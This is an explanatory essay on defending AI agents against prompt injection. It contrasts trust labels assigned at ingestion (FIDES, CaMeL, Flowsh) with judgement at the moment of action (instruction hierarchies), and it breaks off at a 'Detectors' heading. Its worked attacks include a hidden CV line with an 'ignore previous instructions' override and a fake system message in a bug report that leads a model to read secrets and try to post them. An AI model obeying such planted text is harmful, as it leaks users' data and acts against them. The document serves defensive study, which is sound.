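# Trust labels assigned at ingestion versus trust judged at the moment of action

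## What it means for an AI system to trust a piece of text

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, for instance to send an email or pay an invoice. Agents read a lot of text that their owners did not write, such as incoming mail, web pages, shared documents and the output of other programs. Some of the people who write that text want to steer the agent for their own benefit. Anyone who lets an agent act therefore has to decide which text it may rely on and for what purpose.

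Engineers have two main ways to decide how far a system may rely on a piece of text. They can attach a trust label to the text when it enters the system and apply fixed rules to that label later. Or they can wait until the agent is about to act and have a model judge whether to rely on the text behind the action. Many designs combine the two.

### How an agent reads and acts

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". NIST (2026), the US standards agency, emphasizes that agents take autonomous actions that affect real systems, and that attackers may be able to hijack them.

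OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A system or developer message lists the available tools. To use one, the model writes a message addressed to it, with the arguments the tool needs. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool". The software then runs the model again on the longer list, and the process repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn.

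The application sets these roles and the model cannot choose them, so every tool result already arrives with a label of origin. This label is crude because results from the company's own accounts database and from a stranger's web page are both labelled "tool". The model also reads the whole list as one stretch of text, including the user's request and the stranger's page.

Companies usually hold far more text than a model can read in one pass, so many agents depend on retrieval. Software cuts each document into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs, computes a list of numbers that represents each chunk's subject matter, and stores both in an index. When a question comes in, the software computes the same kind of list for it, finds the chunks with the closest numbers, and pastes them into the model's context, which is the text the model reads on that pass. A chunk can easily lose its title,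 author and date unless the index stores them too. A close match also doesn't show that a chunk was written in good faith, because anyone who can add a page to the index can write one that matches a likely question.

Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system. NIST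 uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that cause an agent to take harmful actions. David C advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which whoever wrote the text has direct access to the agent's tools.

### Provenance, reliability and authority

When people say that a system "trusts" a document, they may be referring to its provenance (who wrote it and what they derived it from), its reliability (whether it is true), or its authority (whether it may direct an action). A document often rates well on one of these and poorly on another, and a single trust score hides the difference.

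Provenance can be sound while the content is false. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has properly approved. The payment tool requires signatures from two of three designated approvers. An attacker who controls only one approver's credentials cannot meet this requirement, but an attacker who controls two can produce a false claim that the tool will accept, with valid signatures that correctly show whose credentials endorsed it.

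It is just as common for text from an unknown source to be correct. Suppose a programmer's agent hits an obscure error and finds a fix in an anonymous forum post. The fix is correct, and the agent can confirm that by running the tests.

Text can also be well sourced and true but have no authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats these separately. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and should be more sceptical of a low-quality website, but it should treat instructions in either as information, not commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that fact into account when deciding how to act on the guidance of the people it works for.

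In one of OpenAI's examples, a page with real authority contains harmful instructions. A user tells the assistant to follow the new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. By default, tool outputs have "No Authority", the lowest level in OpenAI's ranking of instructions, but a user can delegate authority to a page, as this user has. An intruder has altered the page so that, among ordinary policy updates, it includes steps to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that these steps make no sense for an IT department and to ask before doing anything.

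OpenAI later revised the document and introduced the new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups the guidance under five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking of instructions was "fundamentally unchanged" and that manipulation by third parties had been added to the listed sources of risk.

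Mixing up the three questions has measurable effects. Zhu and colleagues gave models two versions of each of 24 tasks. The versions looked identical to the model, but an approval claim was true in one and false in the other. In the false version, adding authenticated, delegated authority to the claim raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points, and the rate for Nemotron 3 Super by 33.3 to 37.5 points. Both models' rates rose about as much in the true version. Because the models had no way to tell the versions apart, the experiment measures how much extra weight they give a credential, not how well they detect false claims. The credential combined a verified identity with a grant of authority, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the increases.

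### Three routes from untrusted text to harm

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related division among the ways outside text does damage. The agent may mistake part of the text for an instruction from its user, which is an error about authority. Data from one tool call may end up in the arguments of another where it does not belong. Text that contains no instruction may also bias the agent's assessment. The paper's example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, inside a submission, that leading experts regard it as the best in its field.

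For that last route they state a formal condition. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside material and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. Let δ be an addition that does not change the correct answer, such as self-praise in a paper. The agent meets the condition if, for every such δ,

*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*,

where ⊕ stands for inserting the addition into the material. No existing technique guarantees this, and the reason is awkward. The agent cannot avoid reading the paper, because the paper is the evidence. The condition also suits rhetoric better than lies. A careful reader can discount boasting, but careful reading of a plausible bank account number will not reveal that it belongs to a thief.

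Misplaced data draws on security engineers' long-standing distinction between integrity, which concerns who could have influenced the data, and confidentiality, which concerns who may see it. A message from an unknown sender has low integrity and may not be confidential, whereas a company's payroll file should have high integrity and is highly confidential. A system needs one guard to keep low-integrity data from steering actions and another to keep confidential data from leaving.

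One attack can breach both. In a case from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. An attacker has planted an instruction in a log file, so the report includes secret settings that the agent read while debugging. The user did ask for an email to that teammate, but it should not have contained those settings. Qu and colleagues propose that the system mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, keep the mark across sessions, and block any tool call that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination.

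### A supplier's new bank details

Suppose a company gives an assistant access to its supplier mailbox and internal wiki, and lets it send email and pay invoices. A supplier the company has paid for years writes that it has changed banks and asks the company to pay the outstanding invoice into the new account. The message comes from the usual address and has the usual contact's name. According to a wiki page that any employee can edit, staff must confirm such changes by calling the number already on file.

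The message may well be honest, since businesses do change banks, but it may also come from someone who has got into the supplier's mailbox. The company's mail software can help establish provenance, since it can often verify that the message came from the supplier's domain, but it cannot verify who sent it. The wording is little help in judging reliability, and the phone call would help much more. Authority is a separate matter, because the company decides what may change its payment records. It may well decide that an email is never enough, even if every word is true.

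The fraudulent version of the email needs no prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands aimed at AI systems would find none, because the email reads like an ordinary business letter. The harm comes from the account number, which the assistant copies from the email into a payment. An attacker could also add an injection, such as a hidden line stating that the finance team has already made the call.

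### From storage to tool call

The wiki page enters the system long before the supplier writes. When software splits the page into chunks and stores them at index time, it can also record which page each chunk came from, who last edited that page and when, and who else has permission to edit it. This is a natural point to assign a label because the document is still in its original place with its permissions attached, though nobody yet knows what the text will be used for.

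The email follows a shorter path, entering at read time, when the assistant fetches it and the text goes into the model's context. The mail software can supply the sender's domain and the result of its verification, and the system can label the message as external. Index time and read time are both forms of ingestion. A stored chunk can pass through both, and the system can check or replace its index label when the chunk is read. A model can also make a judgement at read time, for instance by screening the email for hidden instructions, but it has to do so without information about what the assistant will do later.

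The model then combines the texts, for example by writing itself a note that the supplier has a new account and that policy requires a phone call. The note's role is "assistant", but its content comes from an outsider's email and an employee's wiki page. The system therefore needs a propagation rule, which computes a label for derived text from the labels of its inputs. Without one, the account number in the note looks like the assistant's own work. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls, but that few connect those records to show what influenced what. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the complete chain.

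At action time, the model proposes a tool call, such as paying an invoice by sending a given amount to a given account. Software can hold the call, and both approaches do their checking at this point. A label assigned at ingestion has no effect until something consults it. In a label system, this happens in a policy check, where ordinary software applies a fixed rule. The rule might require the account number in a payment to come from the company's own supplier records, with the software refusing any number that traces back to external mail. Under runtime judgement, a model rereads the email along with the proposed payment, and perhaps the wiki page and the payment history, and assesses whether the company should rely on the request.

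Labels assigned at ingestion rely on the text's recorded origin, while trust judged at the moment of action relies on a fresh reading of the content. A rule about origin gives the same answer however persuasive the email is, but it also gives that answer to honest suppliers. A model that reads the content can notice that nobody has made the phone call, or that the new account is in a country where the supplier has no business, but part of what it reads comes from the person under suspicion.

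A very simple origin-based rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant could not pay anything after opening the supplier's email, because the supplier has no right to make payments from the company's account. This would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice that arrives by email, and paying those invoices is most of its job.

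A label only works in this strict way if software enforces it. Developers can also show the label to the model as text, but then the model judges how much weight to give it, and the results vary by model. Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned false claims with false claims from a verified identity. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the protected action in either condition, while Llama 4 Maverick chose it in 98.3% of cases in both. Nemotron chose it in 50% of cases with unsigned claims and in none with verified ones, the opposite of what a designer would expect, and it also became much less likely to act on true claims.

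When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%, but a fixed check at the tool blocked every one of those requests. This is expected, because the check is designed to reject invalid proofs. But it would pass a false claim with valid signatures, because it tests the signatures and has no access to the facts.

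## The case for labelling text when it arrives

People who favour labels at ingestion doubt that a language model can reliably recognise hostile text, because the attacker chooses the wording, can try many versions and needs only one to work. They therefore want decisions about actions to depend on facts that software recorded before the model read the text, chiefly where the text came from.

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99% of prompt injections gets "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe content inspection in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* as an arms race in which attackers respond to each new detector with a new way around it.

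Supporters accept that an agent built this way will do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The researchers deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks, and they think it is worth accepting this limit in exchange for security.

### Ideas from the 1970s

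The approach adapts ideas that security engineers developed for shared military computers. The best-known rules of that period, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, protect secrets. A user may not read material above their clearance, and a program may not copy secret material somewhere less secret.

Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep working across many requests, restates Biba's principle that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs. In one version of Biba's model, the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level then falls to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. This is very close to the rule David C quotes, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text.

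In 1976 Dorothy Denning showed how to combine labels mathematically by arranging them in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a unique least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Software can then compute a label for any mixture of data.

James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force proposed a "reference monitor", a component that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough for people to analyse completely. *APPA* (2026), an agent design, uses the same term for the policy checker around an agent. Supporters of labels do not want a model to make the final decision, partly because people can't completely analyse a language model with billions of parameters using present methods, whereas they plausibly can analyse a short policy function.

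### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that combines these ideas. Information-flow control means tracking labels as data moves through a system and checking them before the data has any effect. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the models, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the attacker can alter some of the data that tools fetch and see the effects of some tool calls.

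Each piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive, written ⊑, so T ⊑ U. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

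For integrity, one untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both sources have in common. Suppose the accounts team and the supplier may read an email, while the accounts team and the directors may read the payment history. Only the accounts team may read a summary of the two:

{accounts, supplier} ⊔ {accounts, directors} = {accounts}

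A designer who wants more detail can also record integrity as the set of everyone who could have written the data. The join is then a union, because anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result.

Tools attach the first labels. A mail tool, for instance, can mark the body of a message as untrusted and list the sender and recipients as its permitted readers. It can label fields separately, so that a date supplied by the mail server is trusted while the body is not. After that, the software that runs the agent computes new labels at each step:

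- When the model replies, the reply gets the join of the labels of everything in the conversation.
- When a tool runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label.

When labelling a model's reply, FIDES assumes that every sentence in the prompt influenced it, because nobody can tell exactly which ones did. *APPA* cites work that narrows this assumption by estimating which inputs influenced the reply.

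### Two policies

Software checks the labels just before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One covers consequential actions, such as payments. Let ℓ*f* be the label on the model's decision to call a tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓ*n* the labels on the arguments. FIDES allows the call only if

ℓ*f* ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ*n* = (T, any set of readers).

In other words, the decision and every argument must come from trusted data alone.

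The confidentiality policy covers calls that send data out. FIDES allows such a call only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of people who would receive the data and *S* is the set of people who may read it. The policy limits the damage from an injection, though it does not stop the injection from taking over the agent. A hijacked agent can send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

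A designer can require a tool call to satisfy both policies or allow it if it satisfies either one. The second option lets a user send a confidential file to someone not on its reader list, as long as no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

With these rules alone, an agent would soon be able to do very little, because one external email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping such text out of the conversation. It draws on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed using one model to plan and call tools and another, with no tools, to read untrusted text.

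When a tool returns a field with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can still use the name in a tool call, and the software fills in the content when it runs the call. If a user asks the agent to post the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack, the planner can do this without reading them. The decision to post is then trusted, although the message is not. This allows finer rules, such as one that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message.

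The agent often needs something from inside a variable, such as a date or a summary. The planner can ask the isolated model for it, and the answer goes into a new variable that inherits the old one's restrictions. An injection in the email can corrupt this answer, for instance by making the summary blank, but the isolated model has no tools for carrying out an injected instruction.

The planner can also restrict the type of answer, for example to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. As the isolated model writes, the software rules out any output that would break the format. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers at the bottom to free text at the top. A policy can then let the planner read a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and still take consequential actions, because even if an attacker controls the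 answer, it's hard to fit an instruction into one bit.

If none of this is enough, the planner can open a variable and read its full content. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, along with its restrictions.

### The supplier's email under FIDES

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the email with the new bank details has arrived. FIDES puts the body of the email in an untrusted variable. The assistant uses the isolated model to extract the amount and the account number, which go into two more untrusted variables, and then proposes a payment.

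The decision to pay is trusted because the planner based it on the clerk's request and had no access to the email. The account number is untrusted, so the policy on consequential actions blocks the payment. A hidden line stating that the finance team has already made the phone call would not change this, because the planner does not receive it and the policy does not depend on it.

A better plan takes the account number from the company's own supplier records, which the company can label as trusted. But the amount comes from the email, so the policy would still block the payment. The company could take the amount from its purchase order instead, or have the clerk endorse the figure, which means agreeing to treat it as trusted for this one payment.

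The assistant can also ask the isolated model whether the email announces new bank details, and accept only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the assistant can ask somebody to call the supplier. A fraudster might get the model to answer "no", but the money would then go to the account already on file.

All of this depends on how the designer writes the policy. Costa and colleagues used a looser version for money transfers in their test, which checks the label on the decision to pay but ignores the labels on the arguments, such as the thief's account number. The fraudulent payment would pass that check because the clerk asked for a payment, so the decision is trusted.

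### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. They used 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, and paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. Using GPT-4o, they compared FIDES with a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the conversation.

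Without policy checks, the basic planner carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21, because its planner could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. With the checks on, neither carried out any. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text in variables mainly lets the agent get more work done while they are on.

These are corrected counts. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 160 successful attacks against the unprotected basic planner and three against FIDES with checks. The researchers checked the successes by hand and removed those where the policy had blocked the action, those the policy permits, and those where the injection only altered text. One of the removed attacks makes the assistant recommend a particular place as gorgeous and worth visiting. This is the biased assessment that Qu and colleagues describe, and FIDES does not try to prevent it.

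The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each planner completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four suites, the unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks. Adding the checks cuts this to 42%, and FIDES raises it to 50%. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled the variables better, FIDES reaches 61% with checks on. Travel is the only suite in the table where the checks don't lower the basic planner's completion rate, because many Travel tools may run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks.

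Much of the remaining loss is intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the data contains. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 10% in travel and 5% in workspace.

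Hiding text can also leave the planner poorly informed. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. This broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted it as a success.

The result of zero successful injections also depends on unusually good labels. AgentDojo has no trust labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right. The researchers also left out restricted answer types, which most of the tasks did not need, so they did not test the one-bit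 argument.

### What explicit secrecy leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that contain different secrets but look the same to an outsider. Let *g* be the combined effect of the actions the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ =L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =L *g*(*d*₂),

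where =L means that an outsider cannot tell the two apart. So the agent's actions must not copy any secret to a place where the outsider can see it.

The definition holds the sequence of actions fixed, so it leaves out anything an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an assistant checks the company's bank balance and asks the supplier for more time only when the balance is low. The supplier can infer from receiving the message that the balance is low, even if the message doesn't mention it. The definition also leaves out timing and the size of network traffic.

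A stronger property, noninterference, would also prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Some supporters of labels object to comparisons with an unprotected agent, because companies that worry about injections rarely let an agent act alone and usually have a person approve each consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many approvals each design needs. Several of its authors also worked on FIDES. An agent with label checks needs approval only when an action breaks a policy.

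In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%. Across the tasks that each agent completed, FIDES needed an average of 18.8 approvals per run of the benchmark, compared with 48.2 for the other agent.

In this comparison, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person asked for approval would stop every injected action. In practice, users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding tool and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate, according to an Anthropic report cited in *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026). This makes reducing the number of prompts more valuable, though people may still approve the remaining ones too readily.

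### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses a gap in the two-model pattern. In the paper's example, which Willison repeats, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so an injection there cannot change the plan. But the isolated model does read them, and an injection can make it return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

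CaMeL closes the gap by turning the plan into a program. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes the steps in a restricted form of Python. For the supplier's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email("supplier")
amount = ask_isolated_model("What is the total?", email, Number)
account = look_up_supplier_account("supplier")
send_money(account, amount)
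```

A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Here it would record that the amount came from the email and the account number from the company's records. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the call, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. If the program had taken the account number from the email, a policy could deny the payment or ask the clerk.

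According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner can inspect a variable and change its plan. CaMeL's policies are more flexible because they are functions, which can test conditions that a simple ordering of labels cannot express. But *SPA* points out that the security guarantee then depends on someone having written each tool's policy correctly and completely. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain these policies, and that repeated requests for approval wear people down.

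A CaMeL policy also checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the whole program before any of it runs. This suits rules about order, such as one that forbids a payment to a new account before somebody has made the phone call. If the program breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the problem and can try again before any tool runs.

In tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo, almost no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed varied considerably. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o as 53.6% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. In that paper's own runs, an undefended agent completed 83.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL's released code was rerun, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). *Kairos*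 (2026) reports that with CaMeL's policies switched on, the agent completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.0% for an undefended agent, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded.

These tests were set up differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. The policies may explain some of the variation, since Garby and colleagues found that turning them on halved CaMeL's utility on the banking suite.

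CaMeL also needs more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that on the median task it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applied the design to 17 tasks on a computer desktop, attributes most of the cost to the planning model, which has to write long plans in advance to cover every situation that might come up.

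CaMeL had no formal proof, and Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to leak past its tracking. They built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave computer-checked proofs that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs in which the agent writes and runs code. On AgentDojo's banking suite, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies switched off. So an agent can have a guarantee stronger than explicit secrecy and still be useful, at least on banking tasks.

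### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released a version of FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent can read reports, read and write files in the project, and post public comments.

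An attacker files what looks like an ordinary report of a failed build. At the end, a fake system message claims that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets. It tells the agent to read the file that holds them and post the contents as a reply. In the walk-through, the model falls for this:

1. The agent reads the report. The tool that fetches it labels the whole text as untrusted and public, including the fake system message.
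2. The model follows the instruction and reads the file of secrets. The framework allows this, but the file's contents have the label "private", so the conversation is now both untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post the secrets in a comment. The developer has limited the comment tool to public data, so the framework blocks the call and asks a person for approval, naming the tool and the label that caused the block.

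If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a project file instead, the framework would have blocked that too, because the developer has set the file-writing tool to refuse untrusted input. In both cases the defence works even though the model follows the attacker's instructions.

The example also shows that small configuration choices matter a great deal. According to Microsoft's introduction, untrusted text in the conversation is enough to block the comment tool, but in the sample code and the walk-through, the limit on private data blocks it. That limit alone would not stop an injected comment containing only public text, such as a link to a malicious download.

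By default, the framework replaces untrusted text with a variable and sends any questions about it to an isolated model, so the main model would never see the fake system message. The walk-through switches this protection off. The protection requires running a second model, and the main agent has to work from summaries. Microsoft considers the labels unnecessary for an agent that has no powerful tools, or for one that takes all its input from a single trusted source and sends all its output to a single trusted destination.

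Microsoft lists several limitations of the framework. It treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. One untrusted report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. The approval prompt shows the user only part of the label information. The isolated model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up.

In this example the developer knows what each tool does and can set its limits in advance. That is much harder with a command line, where one command can start other programs, read dozens of files and contact a server. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh to extend the approach to such commands. It runs each command in a closed environment, records which files and network sources the command reads, and combines their labels. It holds back file changes until it has checked them against the policies, and it checks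 network requests before they leave.

Flowsh also stores labels with the files. If the agent saves text from an untrusted web page and opens the file a week later in a new session, the text is still labelled untrusted.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it cannot guarantee that an action is safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. They also ran 19 injection attacks with no human approval available, giving the attacker full control of the model's output once the injection had taken effect, and none succeeded.

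## The case for judging when the system is about to act

How far an assistant should rely on a piece of text depends on what it will use the text for. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant which suppliers have announced new bank details this month. A supplier's email giving new details is excellent evidence, because it is the announcement. If the clerk instead asks the assistant to pay that supplier, the same email, with the same sender, wording and label, is poor evidence for the account number.

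Other evidence can change the answer too. Once somebody has called the number on file and the supplier has confirmed the new account, the company can reasonably pay into it. A label assigned when the email arrived could not reflect the payment request or the call, because neither had happened yet. People who favour judging at the moment of action conclude that the system should wait until it has these facts.

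A system that uses labels can also run a policy check at the moment of action and take into account which tool the agent wants to use, but somebody has to write that policy in advance, for tasks they can only guess at. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of how much the circumstances matter. The same command for uploading code is routine if the code goes to the team's private repository, and a leak if it goes to a public one.

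### Tasks that outside text has to direct

The case is strongest when the user wants outside text to shape the action. Suppose a user asks an assistant to add to the calendar any meetings that a colleague, Maria, requests by email. Maria proposes Thursday at three in a particular room. The user's request gives no time or place, so the assistant has to take both from the email. A rule that every argument in a tool call must come from trusted data would block the entry. A reader who knows the request can see that the user wanted the assistant to use the time and room from the email, but would not have wanted it to obey another line telling it to send Maria the sales forecast.

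*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes this distinction precise. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result contains the file's identifier, which the agent needs, and a request to send a copy to an attacker. Using the identifier fills in a detail of an action the user has authorised, whereas sending the copy would add an unauthorised action.

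Let *c* be a proposed tool call, *O* the outside text and *U* the user's request. The researchers' central point is that

Induced(*c*, *O*) ⇏ Permitted*U*(*c*).

When outside text leads the agent to propose a tool call, the user's request may or may not permit that call. Some defences lose useful work because they treat the influence itself as a sign of attack. One of them, MELON, reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls to find those that the outside text caused. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend heavily on what the agent discovers along the way, MELON cut the rate of successful attacks from 16.07% to 0.69% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 65.0% to 48.9%.

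Users can also delegate a series of decisions. When a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, Qu and colleagues count the actions that come from the recipe as authorised "within the delegated scope". A recipe can presumably lead a shopping assistant to order saffron, but not to change the delivery address. That limit depends on what the user meant, so knowing where the recipe came from is not enough to determine it.

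The supplier's email requires a different sort of judgement. A careful bookkeeper would phone the supplier before paying, because a wrong payment is hard to recover and a call takes little effort. A model that reviews the payment could also hold it and ask the clerk to phone the supplier.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers have tried to build this kind of judgement into the agent's model. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which a model gives priority to instructions from more privileged sources. They trained a model to follow both higher- and lower-ranked instructions when they were compatible, and to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction when they conflicted.

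OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) expanded this into a procedure with six levels of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by its system messages, the developer, the user and a set of default guidelines. Quoted text and tool results rank lowest. The model collects the instructions from the system, developer and user messages and gives each the authority of the message it came in. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake.

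Judging an instruction's authority by the role of the message it appears in can give the wrong result, and OpenAI expects the model to notice when it does. In one example, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary to send to the team. A postscript to the article asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The postscript is plain text in the user's own message, so by role alone it has the user's authority. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, forward nothing, and ask whether the user intended the postscript's instruction.

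The model should also look at where an action would send data. In another example, a user gives their income and Social Security number and asks about a tax credit. The model finds a web page that recommends checking eligibility through a link containing both numbers. OpenAI wants the model to ignore the link and look for a more legitimate source.

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on context. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz points out that the principle on controlling side effects has moved from the top level to the user level, where a user can explicitly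 override it. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies let the model decide how much weight to give outside text.

This mechanism takes in the list of messages with their roles and outputs the agent's next message or tool call. It produces no separate verdict for software or a person to inspect, so if the supplier's email misleads the model, nothing else in the mechanism will catch the error. Training also makes the intended behavior more likely without guaranteeing it, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. A ranking of instructions also helps little when the text contains a thief's account number but no instruction.

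### Detectors

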